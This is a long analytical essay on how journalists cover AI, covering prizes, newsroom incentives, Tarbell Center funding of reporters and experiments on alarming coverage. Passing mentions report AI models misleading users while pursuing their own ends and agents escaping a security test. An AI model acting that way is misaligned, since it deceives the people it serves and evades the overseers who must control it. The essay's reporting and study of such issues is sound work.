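Other critical work on AI has won prizes. Business Insider's staff received a George Polk Award for a series on what data centres do to nearby communities and the environment (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider, STAT News win Polk Awards*). A list of winners on Talking Biz News also includes "Denied by AI", an investigation by the health news site STAT into AI's consequences for vulnerable Americans.

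But a reporter can win awards without exposing a scandal. The Information, a business news site, won awards for breaking news about OpenAI and for a newsletter about deals. The Online Journalism Awards have a category for reporting that describes AI clearly and accurately, and the 2026 winners announced by Aspen Digital (2026) include Bloomberg's "Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Machine" and a series about "AI boyfriends" from Hearst's Connecticut newspapers.

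At least three of these seven winners are about harm, and none is mainly about extinction. Seven winners are too few to establish a rate. A proper test would compare the winners with the entries they beat, because if most entries were critical, even neutral judges would pick mostly critical winners.

Still, the winners suggest which negative stories other journalists admire. Horwitz and Tham had documents, while a presenter who passes on a scientist's guess about the end of the world has nothing comparable. Victoria Derbyshire was mocked for saying "Wow" on Newsnight. An ambitious reporter therefore has more reason to investigate Meta than to publish forecasts of doom. That suits advocates who want outside oversight of AI companies better than it suits those who want the public to hear about extinction.

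### The claim about The New York Times

Reporters also have to please their editors. In 2022 Kelsey Piper, who covered AI for Vox, tweeted that New York Times reporters had told her of a "top-down decision" against positive coverage of technology, even when a positive story was true and newsworthy. She was supporting the commentator Matt Yglesias, who had written that the newspaper had deliberately moved from business or consumer coverage of the industry to tough investigative coverage that was always oppositional and occasionally unfair. Yglesias has since deleted his post, but a comment under *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting* reproduces both posts.

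Piper later gave a milder account on Patrick McKenzie's podcast, in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. She said a couple of people who had recently left the Times felt they had received the message that its goal was to find things in the industry that needed holding to account. She had considered whether they were just disgruntled, but thought most were serious people with good judgment. Other Times staff had told her they felt no such pressure and would be outraged by it. McKenzie, who once worked in communications at the payments company Stripe, dismissed this denial. Neither he nor Piper cited a memo or named an editor.

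The content analysis by Vicsek and colleagues found a cautious tone across the Times and two other leading newspapers, which is milder than the constant opposition Yglesias described. This doesn't settle the matter, because the study looked only at articles about AI, and reporters would probably also write cautiously if they simply knew that their editors liked investigations.

Other outlets also became more critical around this time, so a secret order is less necessary as an explanation. McNeil (2021), in *The end of the Silicon Valley insider critic*, recalls that critical coverage of Google, Facebook or Amazon was relatively hard to find ten years earlier. Veteran technology writer Ashlee Vance agrees that reporters used to be too soft, but thinks they overcorrected after a change around the 2016 election. In Talking Biz News' *Vance on what's wrong with tech coverage*, he stands by his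 remark that much mainstream coverage "feels like activism", and applies it to the Times, the Washington Post and, to a degree, Bloomberg.

Even if Piper's original claim is right, it explains hostility to technology companies, not fear of extinction. Cade Metz, who covers AI for the Times, described one group's concerns as "near-religious" in an August 2025 article. When an interviewer objected, Metz said readers need to understand that nobody knows how to get from today's technology to something that could destroy humanity.

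### Access to sources

A reporter who depends on company sources has a reason to be kind to companies. McKenzie describes an old bargain in which technology companies gave reporters news that would sell papers, and reporters listened when the companies had something to promote. If a company made a mistake, its press office might confirm the story off the record, which helped the reporter get it right. A reporter who seemed hostile could lose both the news and the confirmations.

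The bargain could produce very flattering journalism. The Nation (2026) describes how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz got the New Yorker to run a long article praising its co-founder Marc Andreessen in 2015. The firm came to dislike the press once reporters began asking critical questions about one of its companies, and it hired journalists to run its own media operation. In *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, Loewinger complains that many journalists gave Silicon Valley executives uncritical interviews instead of pressing them on how their companies misled workers. Uber, for example, had exaggerated its drivers' earnings and reached a settlement that paid them almost $20 million.

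A show can also make money from friendly access to the people it covers. TBPN is a daily online talk show built around interviews with big names in technology. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*, TBPN had a team of eleven and around 70,000 viewers an episode. It earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected more than $30 million in revenue in 2026. OpenAI bought the show and promised that it would stay editorially independent.

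Reporters can cover a company well without access to its executives. Roush (2026), in *When a biz reporter covers just one company*, quotes a Columbia Journalism Review article about four reporters who each follow a single large corporation. They spend years collecting its secrets but rarely gain access to its leaders. Piper similarly reported on OpenAI without its cooperation. She learned that the company was telling departing employees it would cancel their vested equity, often worth a great deal of money, unless they promised never to criticize it or reveal the promise. She emailed OpenAI exactly what she had found and asked to discuss it. OpenAI didn't reply, and she published anyway.

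Piper thinks that five years earlier she would probably have got an off-the-record answer. She regrets the change, because the company might have fixed the policy before the story appeared. A company that refuses to talk also can't point out mistakes before publication. But companies have reasons to refuse. McKenzie recalls that some technology workers answered a reporter's flattering email and were called unkind names in the next day's edition.

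Frightening stories can depend on access as well. In 2023 Metz broke the news that Geoffrey Hinton was leaving Google to warn about AI, which required Hinton's cooperation. Coxon gave his exclusive to the Wall Street Journal. A reporter who gets an interview with an insider who wants to warn about AI has much the same reason to go easy on them as TBPN has with a chief executive. Metz says he pushed back on much of what Hinton told him and reported that former students of Hinton's disagreed with him.

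### What AI journalists say about their motives

Weiss-Blatt asked prominent AI journalists why the panic over AI had been so much more extreme than the earlier backlash against social media. In the answers she published, none of the journalists mentioned their own careers.

Some journalists attributed negative coverage of AI to its readers. Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker said people naturally pay more attention to threatening news. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed a lifetime of films in which AI takes over the world. Others thought the technology justified it. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said that AI's implications are more extreme than social media's and that long-term worries grow out of harms people can already see. Will Knight of Wired stressed how little anyone knows about where AI is heading.

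The closest thing to an admission that journalists gain from alarming or critical stories comes from people describing journalism in general. Timothy B. Lee, whose essay Weiss-Blatt quotes, wrote that competition discourages careful work because shallow or sensational stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers. Piper told McKenzie that many technology reporters have targets for the number and kind of stories they write. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, interviewed in *Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine*, called AI "the best beat" because it is a story about power and full of eccentric people. She also complained that hype leads journalists into embarrassing mistakes.

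Self-descriptions like these are weak evidence of motive. Few reporters would tell an interviewer that they write alarming stories to advance their careers, and a reporter may sincerely believe in accountability while also enjoying the attention. Self-descriptions are more useful when they include something unflattering.

Neely's interview does. When Rose asked whether he ever looked at his list of stories and thought "we're kind of the doomer desk this week", Neely laughed and conceded part of the point. He said that AI's disruption is already visible, while many of its benefits are still theoretical, which makes the good news harder to report. He also admitted that NPR had been slow on the Hugging Face break-in. Information came out in dribs and drabs, and his team took a few days to grasp how serious it was. A desk hunting for frightening stories would be expected to pounce on that one.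 (NPR's AI coverage had just received a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is a separate possible influence.)

### Self-interest and the public

Most good investigations serve both the public and the journalists who write them, though critical journalists are accused of serving only themselves. Horwitz and Tham won a Pulitzer, and parents learned something they needed to know about Meta's chatbots, so it's impossible to tell from their series which reward mattered more to them. Cases where the more impressive story is not the more informative one would be a useful test.

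Nieman Lab gives an example from 2017, when an iPhone update slowed down older phones. Reporters quoted Apple's explanation that the change stopped phones with ageing batteries from shutting down unexpectedly. Most still presented the update as a scandal, and few if any tried to find out whether Apple's solution was a good one, which people with old iPhones would have wanted to know. In 2022 the Times reported that LinkedIn had run "social experiments" on 20 million users. LinkedIn had been showing different versions of its service to different people and comparing the results, as Upworthy did with its headlines.

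Both cases reflect badly on the journalists, but neither proves that they were seeking recognition. A reporter rushing to meet a deadline could also have skipped the question about batteries. To distinguish ambition from haste, it would help to know what reporters do when they have time, whether they return to an alarming story after new evidence weakens it, and whether they publish important stories that are unlikely to attract many readers. NPR's Huo Jingnan published one such story, reporting that the outside evaluators who test AI models before release say they get too little time and that their results don't predict a model's behaviour very well.

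A newsroom could also test whether clicks affect tone by hiding traffic figures from half its AI reporters for six months and comparing their stories with everyone else's. If their stories became calmer, clicks had been affecting the tone. If nothing changed, the alarming tone more likely came from the reporters' own judgment, their editors or the events themselves.

The result of such a test would not settle whether any particular story is true. If Horwitz and Tham had cared only about the Pulitzer, Meta's internal documents would be just as genuine, and anyone who doubted the series would still have to find an error in it. A story can also be useful whatever the reporter's motive. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay calling for more such reporting, says the news site 404 Media revealed that an AI platform was generating images that "could be categorized as child pornography", and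 a cloud computing company then stopped working with the platform.

Motive matters more when readers can't check a claim. If a story relies on an anonymous source or on one researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction, readers have good reason to ask what the source and the reporter stand to gain. Weiss-Blatt advises finding out who is warning and who pays for their work. That advice is reasonable for such stories, and it applies equally to an interview on a talk show that OpenAI owns.

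Reporters acting in their own interest can also mislead readers with accurate stories. If a reporter covers every hospital where an AI system fails and none where it works, regular readers will get the wrong idea of how often AI fails, even if each article is correct. To correct that impression, someone would have to find the hospitals the reporter left out.

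## Newsroom money from donors who back AI safety

Careful reporting on AI takes time, and many newsrooms can't afford to pay for it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that started in 2022, funds some of this reporting. It trains journalists, covers their salaries while they work at outlets such as TIME and Bloomberg, and gives grants for individual stories. Most of its money comes from donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics accuse it of buying frightening coverage.

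Tarbell has put dozens of reporters on AI stories. Nobody has shown that a donor dictated any of those stories, and nobody seems to have checked whether they are more negative than other journalists' work.

### Who funds Tarbell

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI-safety grants, lists about $26 million in gifts to the center from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of that. It manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

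Coefficient Giving was open about its aim. It gave Training for Good $999,000 for the early fellowship. Tarbell's founder, Cillian Crosson, had helped start the charity. The foundation's record of the grant, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, lists it under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

Tarbell's own aims are broader than its donors' but overlap with them. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center wanted newsrooms to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and it listed journalists' scepticism about severe AI risks as one reason they would fail to. It also talked about exposing corporate lobbying and holding companies to their safety promises, which are ordinary goals for a reporter. Still, anyone who donated after reading the appeal would have expected more coverage of AI's dangers.

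### Fellowships and grants

The fellowship is Tarbell's best-known programme. Applicants complete a work test, then interview with Tarbell and with newsrooms. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, successful candidates spend three months in training and nine months as reporters at a host outlet. Pay for the 2027–28 class runs from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. Some fellows stay for another year, and Tarbell has paid for some of these extensions.

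Tarbell also gives story grants of $1,000 to $20,000 to freelancers and staff journalists. It tends to fund people who have already published at least one piece like the one they propose, according to GFMD, a journalism-support network. Journalists can apply without an outlet, but in the 2025 round they needed a letter of interest from an editor before Tarbell would pay, and the outlet had to be able to accept grant money (GFMD's *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*).

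In October 2026, Tarbell began a much larger programme, through which it plans to give newsrooms and other media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027, some of it for new reporting teams (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast hosted by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the reporter whose conversation with Bing drew many readers in 2023. NPR is also getting $250,000 for a second project (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

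Tarbell promises that none of this money buys influence over the journalism. Fellows work under the host outlet's editors, and Crosson says Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Tarbell makes a similar promise about story grants, which a panel of experienced journalists judges. Creative Writing News calls the panel independent, but that slightly overstates it, because one of the five members it names, Shakeel Hashim, edits Tarbell's own publication, Transformer. Another member is Newton. His podcast's grant came from a different programme, so he didn't necessarily have any part in awarding it, but the group of people who give and receive this money is small.

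Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* page names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, says that funders have no part in its editorial choices, and links to a list of Tarbell's other funders. The disputes have been about readers who had no reason to look up this information.

### The NBC disclosure

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. The article's author was a Tarbell fellow at the time and received a salary from Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the fellowship and about money that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, had given to Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a note to the article explaining the connection.

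*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by the news site Semafor, is the fullest account of the dispute. According to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. The company declined to comment. Crosson called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the journalism without addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company stressed that their own editors supervised the fellows, but wouldn't discuss the matter on the record.

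NBC should have published the note from the start. A gift of $150,000 to an organization that has raised $26 million is unlikely to have affected the article, but readers couldn't judge that without knowing about it. The note arguably left out a more important connection. Tani describes Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as having ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Readers of an unflattering story about OpenAI might care more about that than about the Future of Life Institute's small share.

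Tani credits Tarbell fellows with scoops, including stories critical of OpenAI and Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow but ended the arrangement before publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

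### The TIME cover

In September 2026 Townhall made a similar complaint about "The AI Tipping Point", a TIME cover story by Harry Booth, Naomi Nix and Billy Perrigo. The site said Booth and Perrigo had ties to Tarbell that TIME had reportedly failed to disclose. Its evidence was a post on X that said Tarbell was funding both reporters. Townhall printed no reply from TIME or Tarbell.

Tarbell's 2025 appeal confirms Booth's connection, listing him as a fellow it had placed at TIME. But placements normally end in May, so he would have been a former fellow by the time the cover story appeared, unless Tarbell was paying for an extension. Townhall doesn't address this. It also offers no evidence beyond the post that Tarbell ever supported Perrigo, so that link remains unconfirmed.

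If Tarbell was paying Booth's salary that September, TIME should have told its readers. The case for disclosure is weaker if the payments had stopped, because magazines don't usually list a reporter's past employers. A former fellow may still share Tarbell's outlook or hope for another grant, but no longer depends on it for a salary.

Newsrooms can easily disclose who funds a reporter's work. For example, Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* told subscribers that Tarbell had supported Kai Williams's work until the previous Friday and that the newsletter was now paying him itself.

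Grant-funded stories can also carry a disclosure. The Dossier's hostile article *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* quotes the usual line: "This story was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism." It complains that most readers have never heard of Tarbell, which is probably true. NBC's disclosure was more useful because it named a Tarbell donor that appeared in the story.

### How donors could affect coverage without dictating it

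Donors can change what the public reads without discussing a story with anyone. They can pay for AI reporting jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist, influence who gets those jobs, and favour certain topics when they award grants.

The evidence that donor money has an effect is strongest for jobs. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs the next month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. A newsroom about to cut staff probably wouldn't have created the post with its own money. The fellowship grew from 7 people in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell said that 42% of its former full-time fellows had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets, so some of the effect lasts after the payments stop.

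It is harder to say how many stories would be missing without Tarbell. In its appeal, Tarbell argues that even a committed technology desk tends to favour product launches and funding deals over long-term trends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose review appears in Manifund's database, was broadly positive about Tarbell but wasn't sure the field needed more money, because technology reporting was already growing every day. Roose and Newton were also well known before Tarbell backed them, and might have found another sponsor.

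Most of the evidence on hiring comes from Tarbell's own job advertisements. When Tarbell recruited its 2025 fellows, it said that ideal applicants were concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. In the next year's call, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, it instead asked for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications". Tarbell also says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The newer wording is fairer, but a programme whose donors worry about AI probably still attracts applicants who share that worry. Newsrooms also interview candidates, so they have a chance to reject a campaigner.

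People who worry about AI may also know more about it. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed, said that the fellows often asked better questions than their senior colleagues and made fewer factual errors. He also said they were critical and looked for the limits of his work. Hobbhahn recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, so he is not a neutral source, but an editor could check his claims.

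Tarbell's influence over topics is explicit. Its 2026 story grants favoured six areas, listed by Otoibhi, in *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*:

- accountability reporting on leading AI companies
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- use by governments and militaries
- effects on jobs
- developments in China

Extinction isn't on the list, although it could come up under several of these headings. Accountability reporting leans towards bad news because few reporters seek grants to show that a company kept its promises. But *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's Reporting Grants*, from the Solutions Journalism Network, says Tarbell also welcomes stories about solutions. Earlier grants paid for articles on AI's energy use, a weapons company's ambitions in Britain, and how to test whether AI models are safe.

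The Washington Examiner reviewed what the 2025 fellows published and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, while only a handful of stories discussed AI's benefits. Most of the examples it gives are near-term harms, such as chatbots that could encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and the energy that data centres use. One example, the tendency of some models to pursue their own ends while misleading users, is closer to what AI-safety advocates fear most.

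This is weak evidence that the money made coverage more negative. The Examiner gave no percentages and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Most of the newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied already mentioned some drawback of AI, and they date from 2021–22, when Tarbell was just starting. A fellow could therefore write mostly about AI's problems and still be typical of the newsroom.

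A fair comparison would put the fellows' stories beside those of colleagues who covered AI for the same outlet in the same months. Tarbell could help with a better comparison, between the fellows and the finalists who reached the newsroom interviews but were not selected, because it knows who those finalists are. If those finalists went on to write just as critically elsewhere, Tarbell's training would be very unlikely to explain the fellows' tone.

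### Other outside money in newsrooms

Foundations often pay for reporting on problems they care about. The Commonwealth Fund, a health-care foundation, supports a fellowship run by the journalists' association JAWS, in which eight reporters examine "disparities and inequities" in American health care (JAWS, 2026). That description sets out what reporters should look for at least as firmly as any of Tarbell's six topics does.

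Tarbell's promises also resemble the usual rules for this kind of funding. The nonprofit newsroom AJI follows a standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News that allows donations for particular topics as long as the newsroom controls the coverage. Report for America places reporters in newsrooms, and its *Fundraising Guidelines* give donors no influence over content. On request, the programme will name anyone who gives $5,000 or more, unless the donor has asked to be anonymous.

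Not all money for critical AI coverage comes from people who fear extinction. The Pulitzer Center gives each of its AI Accountability Fellows up to $25,000 to investigate harms such as government surveillance. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the center accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants.

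AI companies put a lot of money into news organizations. OpenAI has signed deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and Le Monde, among others, according to Nieman Lab's *Articles tagged ChatGPT*. Microsoft and OpenAI are partners in a Lenfest Institute programme that helps newsrooms build AI tools and that gave the San Francisco Standard $150,000 (Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*). The Seattle Times is in the same programme. Both newspapers are also listed among Tarbell's partner newsrooms, so they have links to AI companies and to donors who back AI safety.

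Unlike a fellowship, these commercial deals don't usually pay the salary of the person who writes about the company. They could still make an editor reluctant to upset a partner, especially when the newsroom needs the income. TIME has both kinds of connection. Its editor-in-chief told readers that partnerships with companies such as OpenAI had helped make TIME one of the most-cited sources on services like ChatGPT (Jacobs, 2025). When Townhall complained about the cover story, it mentioned Tarbell but not OpenAI.

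## What alarming coverage does to belief in experiments

A frightening story helps advocates only if it changes what readers think. Researchers have tested this by giving people articles, videos or headlines about AI's dangers and then asking what they believe. Right afterwards, people usually rate the danger higher than they did before, or than people who saw nothing. The changes range from barely detectable to fairly large, and the largest come from the studies with the weakest designs. None of the researchers checked weeks later whether the changes had lasted.

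The best experiments find no consistent sign that extinction stories make individual readers stop caring about lost jobs or biased software, a worry some critics have raised. The experiments don't show how these stories affect what newspapers put on the front page or how legislators spend their time.

### What an experiment can show

Someone who reads a lot about AI's dangers may worry because of what they read, or they may have been worried already. An experiment can separate these explanations because the researcher decides who reads what.

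In the simplest design, researchers ask people the same question before and after they read an article. Suppose their average estimate of the chance of an AI disaster rises from 10% to 15%. The article may have caused the rise, but the first question may also have contributed by making people think about the risk. Some of them might have given a higher number the second time even if the article had been about an unrelated subject, such as gardening.

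A control group helps separate these explanations. The researcher randomly assigns people to read either the AI article or an unrelated one about gardening, then asks both groups the same question. If the AI group averages 15% and the gardening group 13%, the AI article's effect was probably about 2 points, not 5.

Participants may also guess the purpose of the study and give the answer they think the researcher wants. This is a serious problem if a survey asks about AI and extinction, shows a video on the subject, and then repeats the question. A control group removes only part of the problem, because the people who saw the video can still guess. Asking the question only once helps, as does asking it a month later in what looks like a separate survey.

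Even a perfect experiment measures people who agreed to read the article. Outside the experiment, many of them would have scrolled past it.

### Fifty people at a time

The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes ten before-and-after surveys by Alexia Georgiadis, each with 50 participants from the United States or the Netherlands. The Observatory campaigns to make the public aware of extinction risks, so it had an interest in the result.

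Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, starting with the most likely. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Then they read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears or a 500-word explanation from Vox, and answered again. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list or added it, with an average of 40%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

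With only 50 people per survey, chance can shift these shares a lot. The margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 14 percentage points for a share of one half and a sample of 50. The true share could plausibly be from 51% to 77% where the survey found 64%, and from 14% to 38% where it found 26%.

Some items probably worked better than others. If all ten had moved 40% of people, the typical gap between the highest and lowest results would have been about 21 points from luck, and the actual gap was 38. But a campaigner couldn't use the results to pick the best item with much confidence. Videos did better than articles on average, but they featured Hawking and Elon Musk, whose fame may have mattered more than the format.

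The scoring is also biased towards finding an effect. Participants who moved AI up counted as more aware, while those who moved it down counted as unchanged, so careless or random answers could only push the result upwards. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the 40% this explains. It is probably a small part, because more than 90% of participants hadn't mentioned AI or robots the first time, and had instead named dangers such as climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

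The articles and videos clearly brought AI to mind, which is unsurprising because participants had just spent several minutes on the subject. More surprisingly, about 60% of them still didn't move AI up their list, even though they had just been warned that it could wipe out humanity.

The percentage estimates are hard to take literally. Before seeing anything, participants gave AI an average 13.5% chance of ending the human race within a century, yet hardly any had named it as one of the three most likely causes. Many people who have never thought about a question will still give a number when asked for one in a survey. The rise to 20.3% probably means that people felt more worried, but it is weak evidence of what they would bet on.

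Advocates may not want to count such a rise as a success in itself. One reader of the study's summary objected to the goal of giving more people "a new nightmare to stress them out", and another suggested asking whether people would fund research to make AI safer. The Observatory replied that people can handle the emotion and have a right to know.

### The follow-up

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys, each of 50 Americans. This time it also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10, and the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The share who moved AI up their list ranged from about 30% for two Fox News items to 52% for one from The Economist.

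The Observatory suggests that reputable outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with an average of fewer than 60% for Fox News. But with seven samples this small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 19 points between the best and the worst, and the actual gap was about 22. Both Fox News items came last, but this is only suggestive.

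The percentage estimates fit the theory less well. The Fox News video raised the average estimate by about 8 points, as much as The Economist did. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME raised it by 11 points, while another TIME article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by only about 4. Trust in the magazine can't explain that difference. For several items, the median (the middle person's answer) moved much less than the average, so some of the rises came from a few people who changed their answers a great deal.

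The follow-up also gives a rough idea of how ordinary coverage had affected belief in the meantime. In December 2022, about 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before they were shown anything. In April 2023, when ChatGPT was widely covered in the news, 12.3% did. That is a rise of 78%, not the 178% given in the Observatory's summary. Coverage may not account for the whole rise, because the two groups were different people and the earlier one included Dutch participants.

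Neither round tested how long the effects lasted. According to the summary of the first round, about half of such effects persisted in earlier research, which is a reason to hope these would too. A survey company could find out fairly cheaply by inviting the same people back a month later.

### One sentence and a picture of the Terminator

Studies with control groups have found smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the "social progress" and "Pandora's box" frames on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020.

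All participants read a short definition of AI. One group then read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read that some people say it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and the control group read neither. Participants also saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, harmless-looking robots, or villainous film AIs including a Terminator, or they saw no pictures. They then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a support score from 0 to 4.

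| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically reliable, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's scores are). If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who had read about social progress would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

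Support was 0.09 points lower among people who read the end-of-humanity sentence than among those who read no sentence. Each group had fewer than 500 people, too few for Bingaman and colleagues to distinguish such a small difference from chance. The sentence may have had a small effect or none, but a large effect is unlikely.

Pictures made no reliable difference by themselves, though they seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who got the hopeful sentence with pictures of voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who got the frightening sentence with pictures of film villains. These are the extremes of 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, so the true gap is probably narrower. An editor who puts a picture of the Terminator above a calm article probably does less harm than critics of such pictures fear.

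A single sentence beginning "Some say" is only very mildly alarming. The Observatory's surveys may have found bigger changes because full articles give reasons, names and details, or because the surveys had a weaker design. It's hard to tell without a study that gives full articles to one group and withholds them from another. The two sets of results also concern different beliefs, and someone can decide that AI might kill everyone and still want the government to pay for research on it.

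### Less trust in the press

A frightening article can also change what readers think of journalists. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) expected this change to be positive. They reasoned that people who read about AI's ability to produce convincing fakes would become unsure what was real and turn to journalists, who check their facts.

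In June 2023, researchers randomly assigned 658 Dutch adults to six groups of about 110. Five groups read versions of a news article about generative AI and disinformation. One version was neutral, one was alarming, one emphasized what society could lose, one emphasized what it could gain, and one played down the threat. The control group read about older workers. Everyone then judged whether four captioned news pictures were real and said how certain they were. Two were genuine and two were AI-generated.

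None of the articles made people significantly less certain about the pictures. But people who read the alarmist version trusted journalism less than the control group, by 0.44 points. The average score was 4.85, and the difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation. The version about losses lowered trust by 0.35 points. None of the articles made people more inclined to follow or pay for journalism.

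The five AI articles didn't differ significantly from one another in their effect on trust in the press, so the alarmist article may have done no more harm than the neutral one. Perhaps any reminder that AI can fake the news makes people a little warier of all news.

The result could also be luck. Dobber and colleagues compared five articles with the control group on six measures. One or two of those 30 comparisons would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance, and two did. But the groups had reported similar trust in news before they read anything, so it's unlikely that the control group happened to contain more trusting people.

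This study is only indirectly relevant to advocates who warn about extinction. Its articles were about disinformation, which gives readers an obvious reason to doubt what they read. An article about AI agents escaping from a security test doesn't give them that reason, so it might not affect their trust in journalism.

### The distraction argument

Many critics of extinction stories accept that the stories can frighten people, but object that the fear is about the wrong thing. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Lennard (2026) argued that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI war machines while technology executives get incredibly rich. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish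 humanity on their own* (2026) makes much the same complaint about Coxon's warning, which it says obscures harms such as environmental damage and job losses.

The argument is at least three years old. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an early version, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the most disturbing example for this argument. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and that the army often bombed them at home with their families. By his account, Lavender was under human control. The article argues that people who think only about AI escaping control will overlook the harm it does when it works as its users intend.

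The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* focuses more on blame. It argues that the more people talk about what AI might decide to do on its own, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do with it now. A company whose product hurts someone would much rather discuss a future superintelligence than its own decisions.

These writers make different claims, some easier to test than others. Readers might worry less about present harms. Editors and legislators might spend less time on them. Or everyone might keep worrying about them but hold the companies less responsible.

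*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by creating hype and attracting investment. A critic who makes this argument has to show that hype and investment have grown, that talk of extinction caused the growth, and that the growth takes attention from present harms. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and the rush to build AI then made more people worry about extinction. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

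### Do readers stop worrying about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about readers directly in three experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

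Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants at random to four groups. One saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but be similar in style.

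Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05.

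| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
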